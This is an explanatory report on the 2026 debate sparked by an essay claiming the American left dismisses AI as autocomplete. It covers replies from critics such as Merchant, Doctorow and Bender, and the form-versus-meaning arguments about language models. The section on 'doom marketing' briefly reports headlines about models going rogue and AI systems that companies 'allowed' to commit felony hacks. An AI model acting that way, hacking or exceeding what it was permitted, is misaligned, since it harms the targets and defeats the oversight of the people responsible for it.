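# "The left is missing out on AI": the dispute over progressive skepticism about AI

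## What the essay argued and who agreed

*The left is missing out on AI* is an essay by the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, which the newsletter Transformer published on 16 February 2026. Kagan-Kans argued that the American left treats artificial intelligence as fake or trivial, and so gives up its say over a technology that could change the livelihoods of billions of people. By "the left" he mostly meant writers, magazines, academics and the social media users who repeat them. He was less critical of elected politicians. Transformer covers AI policy and is published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds and trains reporters. Brian Merchant, the technology journalist who wrote the fullest reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, called Transformer an "effective altruist" newsletter. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most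 good and has long worried about catastrophe from AI.

Much of the quarrel is about what kind of machine a chatbot is. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are based on large language models, which are programs that engineers train on very large amounts of text so that they can continue text. The basic training task is next-token prediction. Given a stretch of writing, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the real continuation, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Companies then train the model further, for example to give answers that people prefer. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again. This report uses "the autocomplete view" to mean the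 claim that such a program only predicts likely words, and therefore cannot understand or do much of importance.

The essay appeared during a month of excitement about AI. In late 2025, some industry insiders had voiced doubts about the direction of research, and even chief executives were talking about a financial bubble. Then, as John Herrman described in *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), updates to several major models made them much better at writing software, and people grew enthusiastic about Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code with little supervision) from the AI company Anthropic. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, published an essay about AI and jobs that went viral. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) agreed with Shumer that something big was happening, but with nothing else he claimed. Anthropic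 also raised $30 billion. Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, a hostile account of that week, lists Shumer's post and the funding round among the events that had left-wing users of the social network Bluesky arguing over whether the left hates technology.

### The argument

Kagan-Kans opened with a 2025 X post by Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI. Achiam wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future and would one day consider this a generational mistake. Quoting an OpenAI executive first was an awkward way to criticize people who distrust OpenAI, but most of the essay rests on other material, chiefly left-wing writers' published work.

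Kagan-Kans's main examples come from four magazines. The Nation compared what a model knows with what a calculator knows about addition. The New Republic wrote that chatbots only predict the next word and cannot think or understand language. A writer in The New York Review of Books described them as plagiarists that "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of earlier writing, and n+1 said they were very good at processing patterns but had no judgment. Kagan-Kans also cited individuals, among them the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow, who had called AI a word-guessing program in a speech. Tyler Austin Harper, a staff writer at The Atlantic and self-described leftist, had written that language models will never understand anything. Will Menaker, a host of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House, had answered a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China got time travel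 first.

Kagan-Kans accepted that next-token prediction is part of how the models work. But he objected that these writers treated a description of the mechanism as proof that the results could not matter much, and he compared this to conservative arguments about the climate. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* made the same criticism of Harper, arguing that Harper had commented on the definitions of words instead of rebutting the claim that AI will transform the world.

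Kagan-Kans traced the autocomplete view to universities, and above all to Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot". Bender argues that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot, in principle, learn what the words refer to. Because this is a claim about meaning, no improvement in the system's performance could count against it. Kagan-Kans thought she was entitled to that philosophical position, but said that people who repeat it third-hand mistake it for a measurement of what AI can do.

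Kagan-Kans drew on two interviews to explain why academia leans toward skepticism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI and responsibility at the University of Cambridge, said that researchers optimistic about fast progress had disproportionately gone to work in industry, partly because their research needs computing power that universities cannot afford. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long, detailed newsletter on AI, pointed to peer review, which takes so long that a model is a generation or two old by the time a paper on it comes out. Kagan-Kans concluded that the separation had probably made industry too optimistic and universities too skeptical, and that people on the left listen mainly to the universities.

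This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Two well-placed observers describe a drift, but the essay gives no figures on who left or what they believed. Some of the best-known warnings about very powerful AI also come from professors, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. And academics can be hostile to AI without thinking it is weak. A historian who commented under the essay wrote that humanities scholars worry less about whether the models work than about students who get the calculator before they have learned to add.

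The autocomplete view also does not explain why investors have put trillions into models that supposedly do so little, or why ordinary people use them so much. Kagan-Kans argued that it therefore needs a second belief, that the boom is a swindle, as the title of Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* has it. He replied that consumers had taken up ChatGPT quickly and that, by his figures, the AI laboratories' revenues were growing five- to tenfold each year. This is good reason to think that customers find the product useful, but it does not settle whether the companies are worth what investors pay for them. He allowed that a crash was entirely possible, though he doubted that one would stop the technology.

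Kagan-Kans found the left's talk about jobs stranger still. He said its writers claim both that bosses want to replace workers with AI and that AI cannot do the work, a picture he called "practically Cubist". He overreached here, because the two claims are compatible. An employer can dismiss people in favour of a poor substitute because a salesman was persuasive or because the savings appear before the damage, and the passage Kagan-Kans quotes from Doctorow describes this. Whether the claims are true depends on how good the substitute is.

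The essay is more sympathetic to the reasons people became skeptical. Matt Bruenig, founder of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry had a credibility problem because, for a decade or so before language models, it had fixated on blockchains and cryptocurrencies that seemed useless for producing anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that when newcomers hear executives say their product might destroy the world and then see them build it, they conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or do not mean it. Kagan-Kans thought both points were reasons to distrust the companies but not to dismiss the technology. He also thought that saying the technology should not be dismissed had come to carry a high social penalty. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, announced in May 2025 that he would post less on Bluesky because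 AI was such a fraught subject there, a left-wing journalist suggested chasing him off the earth as well.

Politicians are the main exception. Senator Bernie Sanders had been warning that Congress discussed AI far too little. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember then running for the US House on a platform heavy on AI regulation, told Kagan-Kans that constituents came to him worried about what AI could do, not dismissing it. Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, sees the same gap between elected officials and the skeptics, but he thinks the officials are mistaken. His article *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* complained that policymakers across the spectrum believe AI is a revolutionary technology, and that even those who object to its effects "are critics, not skeptics".

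Kagan-Kans wrote that the right is more alert to AI than the left. He meant that the right's factions, from those who want AI built as fast as possible to the anti-technology populists around Steve Bannon, agree that AI is real. He did not mean that the right is wiser, and he described much of the Trump administration's AI policy as alarming. He also judged the conservative intellectual magazines better than their left-wing counterparts, quoting a line each from Commentary and American Affairs and praising The New Atlantis for its philosophical depth.

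### The costs and the proposals

The first harm Kagan-Kans named was that the left would lose control of the agenda. Achiam argued that whoever reaches a large problem first sets the terms on which everyone else will debate it. Bruenig, who is on the left and does not hold the autocomplete view, worried more narrowly and practically that the left would abstain from using AI in campaigns and policy work while the right did not. Kagan-Kans cited a survey of political consultants in support. He also thought inaction would harm the public, because people who believe AI is a bubble about to burst see no need to regulate it or prepare for it.

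His own proposals are brief, and he called them the subject of another essay. The most concrete came from Dean Ball, who had until recently worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Ball said that people who want the state to do more should be the first to ask how AI could help it deliver public services, an aim that policy writers call state capacity. Bores saw an opportunity to improve the electricity grid. AI companies have almost unlimited private money to spend on power, but they now tend to use old coal and oil plants because these are approved faster than a renewable source can be connected to the grid. Bores argued that if that incentive changed, the industry's money could pay for part of a cleaner grid.

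Beyond these, Kagan-Kans mostly listed questions. He asked what form a universal basic income should take, if people turn out to need one, and whether treaties could slow a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He named Aaron Bastani, the British author of *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), as a rare left-wing writer who had thought about such futures, and noted that Bastani's faith in industrial power goes back to Marx. The essay's programme is modest given the size of its complaint. Its two worked-out proposals came from a former Trump official and a Democratic candidate, which is at least consistent with his claim that left intellectuals had not been supplying proposals.

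### What the quotations can show

Kagan-Kans bases his argument on quotations and conversations he selected. He did not survey left-wing opinion or count what the magazines had published. None of the five people he quotes from interviews or correspondence (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Mowshowitz, Bruenig, Bores and Ball) defends the autocomplete view. He represents Bender, Doctorow and the magazine writers only through their published words.

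The essay quotes one sentence from each of four magazines, which is enough to show that editors at prominent left-wing publications were willing to print the autocomplete view as fact. Together with the individual writers the essay cites, these quotations make a fair case that the view was respectable and common in those circles. They don't show how many readers, union members or left-leaning voters share it. The essay also cites a social media post with 70,000 likes, but that is little evidence of the politics of the people who liked it.

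The step from "denies that AI understands" to "ignores AI" is also questionable. n+1's *Large Language Muddle* (2025) describes an "AI upheaval" that encompasses one fear after another, including a personal chatbot for every student at increasingly corporate universities and data centers that will account for roughly a tenth of US energy demand within three years. The magazine's editors may have misjudged where the models were going, but they plainly were not ignoring AI.

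The sample also leaves out Jacobin, the best-known socialist magazine in the United States. In July 2025, Jacobin published *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat*, which described dismissing the grand predictions as hype as a normal response to a frightening prospect, and granted that the companies need the public to believe those predictions. But as its title shows, the article still took the threat seriously. Had Kagan-Kans included Jacobin, his "consensus" would have looked more like a majority, perhaps a large one, on a question the left was still debating.

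### Others who made the case

That argument was already two years old. In January 2024 Jacobin published "Can Humanity Survive AI?" by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who spent five months on it and spoke or corresponded with some three dozen people. They ranged from Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, to Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, researchers known for exposing bias in AI systems. Lovely asked socialists to take seriously the risk that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people, and tied that risk to the industrialists and companies investing heavily in the technology. In early 2025 the election forecaster Nate Silver, who is not part of the left, urged it to engage seriously with AI.

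Some left critics of the industry had also grown tired of the word "hype". By July 2025, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer were warning in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling AI a con, a bubble or snake oil was "dangerously inadequate" as an account of events. They cited an alliance between big technology companies and the far right, the use of AI tools to revoke visas, and a jobs crisis already unfolding. They shared Kagan-Kans's impatience with debunking but were much less hopeful, and they wanted criticism that would help people organize.

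Catherine Bracy, writing from the left after Merchant's reply, mostly agreed with Kagan-Kans, for reasons of political strategy. Bracy wrote in *The Critics are Right* that the right talks about AI as people experience it, through its effects on their children's attention, their relationships and the dignity of their work, while the left either dismisses the technology or responds with governance frameworks and economic theory. On this account, persuading left-wing intellectuals that AI is powerful would fix only half the problem, since they might still respond with more frameworks.

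In The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics*, the conservative columnist Ross Douthat was both frustrated with and grateful to progressives who dismiss AI's economic importance. He was grateful because they often seem to do so in the name of human exceptionalism, the belief that people are different in kind from machines, but he worried that other ideas on the left don't support that belief. Someone who denies that there is a fixed human nature or an immaterial self, he argued, will struggle to say why human agency should come before machine efficiency. Douthat wanted the left to keep its belief in human uniqueness and find better grounds for it, whereas Kagan-Kans saw the insistence on it as an obstacle to clear thinking about AI.

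The most sweeping version of the argument came in June 2026 from Rutger Bregman, the Dutch historian who wrote *Utopia for Realists*. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he addressed "my political family" and accused it of denial. He relied less on what left-wing magazines print and more on figures, such as Anthropic's annualized revenue, which he put at $1 billion in January 2025 and $45 billion in May 2026. He also challenged an MIT report that skeptics often cite for the finding that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots bring no measurable return. Following the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bregman pointed out that the 95 percent included the roughly 80 percent of companies that had never run a pilot. Among those that had deployed AI, about a quarter had succeeded within six months.

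Bregman worried most about power. He argued that rulers historically had to bargain with their subjects because they needed taxes, soldiers and labour, and that democratic rights grew out of that need. States that live on oil money need their citizens less and often treat them accordingly. If machines come to do much of a society's work, their owners could be in the same position as an oil state, a prospect that the researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the intelligence curse. On this argument, AI would weaken the bargain even if it replaced only a sizeable fraction of human work.

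Bregman therefore proposed a fuller program than Kagan-Kans had. He wanted AI expertise inside government, modeled on Britain's AI Security Institute, and treaties like those that followed the first nuclear weapons. He also wanted every citizen to own a stake in the results, and democracies to build many data centers quickly, since by his figures the United States holds 74 percent of the world's computing power and Europe less than 7. He rejected a moratorium, arguing that a data center stopped in California would be built in Texas, and one stopped in Texas would be built in Abu Dhabi.

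Others who share his view of AI's power disagree sharply with him on this point. Lovely returned to the subject in September 2026, arguing in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that managing the risks means taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry. The same month, in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Leigh Phillips (2026) criticized those on the left who call every alarm "criti-hype", meaning criticism that flatters the companies by exaggerating what their products can do. Phillips began with a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime. Bregman's objection about relocation applies to a ban in one state or country. It is weaker against this bill, which would also direct the government to seek international treaties, which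 Bregman also calls for.

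## How left critics of AI replied

Brian Merchant first answered the essay in a few lines of another post, but it kept nagging at him and he wrote a full reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He argued that the left was ahead "in American hearts and minds", and most of his evidence came from organizing. Hollywood's actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to keep executives from using AI to undermine their jobs, and many Americans supported them. In California, the No Robo Bosses Act aimed to limit employers' use of automated systems in decisions about workers. Environmental groups had publicized what data centers consume. Since the first days of the image generator Midjourney, artists such as Molly Crabapple had protested that companies were training models on artists' work without consent. Merchant also credited AI executives with some of the public unease,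 because they had announced that they meant to automate the world's jobs and might create Skynet, the murderous computer system of the *Terminator* films, in the process.

Merchant and Kagan-Kans were partly talking about different people. Kagan-Kans complained mainly about magazines and academics, while Merchant had in mind unions, environmental groups and artists. A magazine can misjudge language models while a union bargains hard over them. Merchant's examples are a good answer to the charge that the left ignores AI. But if anything, they count against the view that language models are just autocomplete, since screenwriters are unlikely to stop work for months over a tool they consider trivial.

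Merchant also wrote that the left was so plainly engaged with AI that one had to wonder whether the people calling it ignorant wanted "to change the very terms of the debate". Kagan-Kans had made almost the same accusation against Emily Bender, whose approach, according to Transformer, was that whoever best changes the terms wins. Both may be right about the tactics, but neither accusation helps a reader decide what AI can do.

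Merchant doesn't think AI is useless. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he agreed that it can write routine code, though people still have to check the results. He had used Google Translate in France and his phone's camera to read the menus on ramen machines in Japan. He called this a useful invention that took nobody's job, because tourists on a week's holiday had never hired interpreters. He didn't know whether AI would be central or peripheral to the average office in ten years. But he disputed that its power is the main question, saying that what has mattered in two hundred years of automation is what a machine allows management to do.

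Merchant's model is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century and the subject of his book *Blood in the Machine*. Skilled knitters made a stocking in one piece. The wide frame, a crude variation on equipment they already used, let less skilled workers produce cloth quickly and stitch pieces of it into stockings, which fell apart sooner at the seam. Merchant says factory owners still ruined the knitters with it, because they could sell the inferior stockings cheaply and ignore the laws on apprenticeship and quality.

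### Who benefits

Gita Jackson, a co-owner of Aftermath and a self-described "hard leftist and gadget lover", found the idea that leftists hate technology confusing, because the leftists Jackson knows adore high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines. Jackson thought the essay treated generative AI as the only technology that matters. Jackson also rejected its comparison of left and right, and saw the real division as between businesses, which have adopted AI and are forcing it on staff and customers, and workers, who mostly have not adopted it.

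Jackson had once believed Silicon Valley's promise that machines would let people work less. Then companies like Uber and Lyft took over an industry, and people had to work more. Jackson learned from this to ask of any new product, "who benefits from this?" Jackson thought AI mainly benefited the people making money from it, and that a fast train network would do far more obvious good for working people. Home printers failed the same test, since they may exist mainly to use up expensive ink.

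This is a sensible question to put to a company, but Jackson's answer was too sweeping. Jackson wrote that AI had so far improved nobody's life or livelihood except those who stood to get rich from it. Merchant's use of AI to read a menu in Japan is a counterexample. The answer can also change, because who gains from a technology depends on who owns it and what the law requires of its owners. That gives the left a reason to want a say in how AI develops, and Jackson and Kagan-Kans could agree on that much.

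Cory Doctorow asked a similar question about the relation between a worker and a machine in a lecture at the University of Washington in December 2025, which he published on his website as *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. In automation theory, as he explains it, a centaur is a person whom a machine assists, such as someone driving a car or using autocomplete. A reverse centaur is a person who serves a machine that sets the work, or "a machine head on a human body", as Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* quoted him. A programmer who spends the day hunting for subtle errors in a model's code is a reverse centaur, while one who chooses to ask the same model for help is not.

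Doctorow thinks investors are paying for reverse centaurs. In a passage of the lecture that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Doctorow said the industry promises investors that AI will be able to do workers' jobs, and that employers will fire those workers, keep half of their salaries and pay the other half to the AI company. He said this promise was the whole growth story behind hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and that ordinary people were now risking their retirement savings on it.

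By June 2026 Cory Doctorow was telling the left not to argue about whether AI can do people's jobs. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) reported that he considers the question a blind alley and thinks what a machine does matters much less than "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to". But he takes a position on that question himself when he argues that AI is a bubble. He says salesmen have convinced bosses to replace workers with systems that cannot do what the salesmen promise. If the systems improve enough to do it, he will lose much of his reason for expecting a crash, though his complaint about who profits will still apply.

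Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), go further than Doctorow and attack the term "artificial intelligence" itself. They call it a marketing term that covers at least five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, such as who gets bail or a loan; classifying things, like faces; recommending films or products; transcribing or translating; and generating text and images. Calling all of these "AI" makes each seem cleverer than it is. Someone impressed by a fluent chatbot may then trust an unrelated program to decide who receives social benefits. Bender and Hanna therefore prefer to say "automation" and ask exactly what a company is automating.

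This is useful advice whatever one thinks of language models. It also shows that "con" does not mean that nothing works or that nothing is at stake. The first chapter describes Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a thief. It also describes apps that produce fake nude pictures of schoolgirls and a system that helped the Israeli military choose targets in Gaza. If Kagan-Kans took the book to mean that AI can be ignored, he was wrong. The book does assume, however, that some tasks "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity", and a list of such tasks from late 2024, when it was written, would need regular revision.

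### Taking a job and doing it badly

Kagan-Kans thought it absurd to warn that bosses will replace workers with a tool that can't do the work. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Kelly Hayes began a podcast interview with Merchant by asking what happens when a technology can remake the world without working particularly well. The critics have several answers, some stronger than others.

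The simplest explanation is that the employer makes a mistake. Jacobin's introduction to the Doctorow interview mentions billboards in San Francisco that urge companies to stop hiring humans, and some managers will believe them. Merchant told Bateman that fear of missing out had driven managers to impose AI from above for two or three years, and that this might now be ending as the bills came in. Doctorow argues that companies may not be able to correct the mistake, because after a crash the AI will be gone and the dismissed workers will be hard to find and rehire. His argument assumes that a crash would take the tools away, but Kagan-Kans had already said that a crash probably wouldn't stop the technology.

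Blix and Glimmer have a better answer, because it doesn't assume that anyone is fooled. Companies often buy a cheaper input and accept lower quality. Suppose a firm pays an illustrator $80 for a picture worth $100 to it, and a model can make a picture worth $60 for $5. The firm gains $20 by hiring the illustrator and $55 by using the model, so it chooses the worse picture. Blix and Glimmer compare this to IKEA furniture that does not survive a second move and fast fashion that falls apart in months. Both spread anyway and crowded out the middle of the market. The argument is weaker where mistakes are expensive, since a cheap legal contract with a serious error may be worse than no contract.

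Something like this has happened to some of the hundreds of people whose accounts Merchant has collected for a series called *AI Killed My Job*. Illustrators told him they used to pay the rent with work the public never saw, such as pictures for a company's internal presentations. An image 60 or 70 percent as good is enough for that kind of work, and illustrators and copywriters reported the largest losses there. Translators said they increasingly check a machine's output, which gives employers an excuse to pay them less. Merchant acknowledged that the people who write to him are partly self-selected, so their stories show how the substitution happens but not how common it is.

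Blix and Glimmer point out that talk of automation is an advertisement to investors and corporate customers, but a threat to workers. They liken it to the compulsory meeting where managers warn staff that a union will sink the company. Employees who believe a substitute is available ask for less, so an employer may not have to replace anyone. Merchant described the same tactic to Bateman, in which employers always present AI as a ready replacement for anyone who thinks of organizing or asking for a raise.

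This way of reconciling the two claims makes it hard to call AI fake, because a cheap substitute has to be good enough to do a great deal of paid work. The critics also disagree about how much work AI replaces. Hanna told GeekWire that AI "is not going to take your job" but would probably make it "shittier", because the tools rarely replace work entirely, while many of the illustrators who wrote to Merchant would say that AI did take their jobs.

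The harder case is a tool that does the work well. If AI output stays poor, customers may tire of it and regulators can insist on standards. If a machine translates as well as a professional at a small fraction of the price, customers gain, and competition will push even a well-meaning employer to use it. Bateman raised this problem with Merchant, noting that human interpreters are skilled but expensive and hard to schedule. Merchant called it the million-dollar question and said he didn't have the answer. Bateman also described a grocery cooperative in his neighborhood that treats its staff well, but said its prices were pushing him to shop more at ordinary supermarkets. Merchant replied that the co-op was an extreme example and that people would be glad to have less cheap rubbish anyway.

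Merchant does have the beginnings of a program. He wants workers to have a democratic say in how employers introduce technology, and he thinks union contracts are the best means so far. The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico, has a contract that requires management to give notice and negotiate before using AI in ways that seriously affect members' work. Merchant said that management had broken the contract, but that the union at least had a way to complain. He also noted that in the Luddites' time people proposed taxing machine-made cloth to support displaced workers, an idea that would be just as relevant if the machines were excellent. A notice clause would help less in that case, because it gives workers a say while the employer still needs them, and Bregman feared that employers would need them less.

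### Critics who set capability aside

Blix and Glimmer think that both camps pay too much attention to what the technology can do. They define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, so accusing someone of hype is making a technical claim. They argue that ending all the exaggeration would solve hardly any of the problems. They would rather treat AI as a set of political projects and ask what each is for. They also dismiss talk of language models thinking or plotting as misinformation.

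Blix and Glimmer's best example is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department program that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. The software will flag some people wrongly. Blix and Glimmer argue that these errors serve the program's purpose, whereas a critic of hype would call them a failure. False matches give a government that wants more deportations more of them, and people who cannot predict whom the system will flag are more likely to keep quiet. They cite the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil. Agents came for him over a canceled student visa, learned that he was a permanent resident, and arrested him anyway.

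One case can't show that officials wanted the errors rather than not caring about them, but the difference matters little to the person arrested. Blix and Glimmer's approach also covers the possibility, which debunkers tend to neglect, that accurate surveillance could be worse than inaccurate surveillance. They say they do not know what should replace the word "hype", but their suggestions include "Techno-Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, an engineer who broke skilled jobs into simple steps that managers could control.

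Bracy reached a similar view from practical politics. Her organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labor, civil rights and consumer groups in California, which assumes that AI will have profound effects. She found Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but still mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She wrote that whether AI is close to matching human intelligence "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because it is already changing society. She attributed much of the left's success with the public to the industry's bad behavior, and complained that progressive work on AI "lacks soul".

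She had recently been to a conference in New Orleans for people from "Bernie to Bannon", organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The participants included religious leaders and parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. She had met almost none of them before and was surprised to agree with them on so much. Together they wrote a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which called for both curbing corporate power and protecting families.

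Bracy is right that a coalition can form without agreeing on a forecast. A parent and a union organizer can support the same rules for chatbots while disagreeing about everything else. But forecasts matter again once the coalition has to choose its priorities. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence is urgent if companies might build it soon, and a distraction if they can't. Bracy's own argument also depends on a modest claim about capability. She wrote that nobody can build a political story on a technology they have conceded is unimportant, and that these systems are "only getting more powerful".

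### Doom marketing

The critics are most skeptical of extinction risk. *The AI Con* opens at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of such a catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think these figures are based on fantasy, make the people building AI look powerful, and distract lawmakers from people like Robert Williams. Merchant calls this kind of talk doom marketing, the use of catastrophic warnings to impress investors, customers and governments with a product's power.

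Merchant had to defend the idea in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI believed there was a decent chance their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that the companies were not acting responsibly. Researchers still at both companies said publicly that they were worried too, and two more AI employees quit. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) told anxious readers that AI would not go rogue and exterminate them. He said they should worry about the companies, which had let their systems hack other firms, supplied governments with machine-generated kill lists and sold software meant to replace workers. AI had done these things, he wrote, because people had programmed and directed it to.

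Four days later, Richard Seymour made the same argument in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). He interprets insiders' warnings of extinction as claims that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

Executives do have this incentive, and it is a reason to discount what they say. It explains Coxon much less well, since he gave up his job and accused his employer of recklessness. A warning can also be both profitable and true, as when pharmaceutical companies make money from fear of real diseases. Showing that the risk is negligible requires an argument about the systems themselves, and Merchant's is weak. The people he disagrees with fear that AI will do things its makers never intended. He answered that people direct it, but he also mentioned a steady stream of headlines that year about models going rogue, and wrote that companies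 had "allowed" their systems to commit felony hacks, which is different from directing them to do so.

Merchant was more interested in the fear's political effects. He thought it had spread this time because the companies were richer, people had seen more of their conduct, and data centers had made the downsides visible. Although he considers the belief false, he wrote that it might help the movement against big technology companies. The next day, in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say* (2026), he and the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor discussed why companies would keep building something they thought had even a small chance of killing everyone.

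Less than two weeks later, Merchant (2026) was gloomier. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, he judged that the story of a deadly superintelligence was beating Donald Trump's story of AI as an instrument of American dominance, and that it left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He recalled that John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said he did so to get money for a summer study in 1956. Fear of extinction may well both recruit people to Merchant's movement and enrich the companies it opposes. Which effect is larger will depend partly on what frightened people ask for, for example whether they want the companies to stop or the most careful company to win.

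## Does predicting the next word limit what AI can do?

People who call a chatbot autocomplete usually mean that engineers trained it to predict text, that it does not understand what it writes, and that it can do little of importance. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence. The companies know how they trained their models. Philosophers still disagree about what would show that a machine understands. Only testing can show what a model can do, and the answer changes every few months. People who hold the autocomplete view infer each claim from the one before, so a fact about training seems to settle what the machine will ever be able to do.

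### Form and meaning

The best-known argument that language models do not understand language predates ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between the form and something outside language. They focused on the speaker's intent, treating meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can convey, and understanding as the recovery of i from e. Because a system trained only to predict text is given expressions without the intents behind them, Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn the relation between the two, however much text it is trained on.

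They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict how one of them will reply, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies convincingly with praise, because praise followed similar messages before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the word "stick" or "bear" to anything.

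The following year, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Bender's lecture slides describe a stochastic parrot as "a system for haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" with no reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about the harm language models can do. OpenAI had trained its model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. The makers of another large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which would also have removed pages by gay and transgender people who had reclaimed some of those words. The paper also warned that readers supply much of the meaning themselves. They are used to sentences written by people with intentions, so they assume such a person wrote the text and may trust it too much when it is fluent.

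Capable models can cause all of these harms. A biased system that people trust does more damage when it can do more work, so the paper is an odd source to cite for ignoring AI.

High test scores cannot refute a claim about meaning, and the claim does not predict low scores either. Bender and Koller's treatment of machine translation is an example. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. Their position is consistent, but it does not help a translator who is worried about work, because the machine's output is equally good either way.

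Bender and Koller made some predictions about behavior that could be proved wrong. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to finish the phrase "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once continued into a story. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". That same year, Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that OpenAI's GPT-3, which had trained on text prediction alone, was adding two-digit numbers correctly.

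Other researchers have disputed the argument or narrowed it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepted the proof under some common definitions of meaning but not others, and noted that it supports no strong prediction about models whose training includes anything besides text prediction. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) rejected the argument's definition of meaning. It held that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, so researchers would have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to determine whether it captures meaning, and could not determine this from the training task.

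*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) has some evidence of that kind. Language models and vision models both store concepts as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar concepts. The two sets of lists match well enough that one can find a visual concept from its text representation. So the octopus could learn a good deal about how coconuts resemble and differ from other things, but it might still need someone to show it which objects in the world the pattern belongs to.

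The most recent version of the argument states the limit as a formula. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measured how uncertain a listener remains about a speaker's meaning M after receiving the utterance U without its context C:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains when the listener knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. Mandarin speakers, for example, often leave out pronouns. If a sentence is equally likely to be about me, you, him or her, the uncertainty is two bits, and a listener who has only the sentence will guess correctly at most one time in four, regardless of how much text they have trained on.

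This is a real limit, but people face it too, and a chatbot with access to the earlier conversation has part of the context. The limit also hardly affects a request to multiply 37 by 48, which means the same thing in almost any context.

### How training goes beyond text prediction

Cheng and Cotterell call the skepticism of 2020 partly prescient, because the most capable models no longer learn from text alone. After the first stage of training, companies have people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and companies then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The target is now the answer people prefer, which may not be the most likely continuation.

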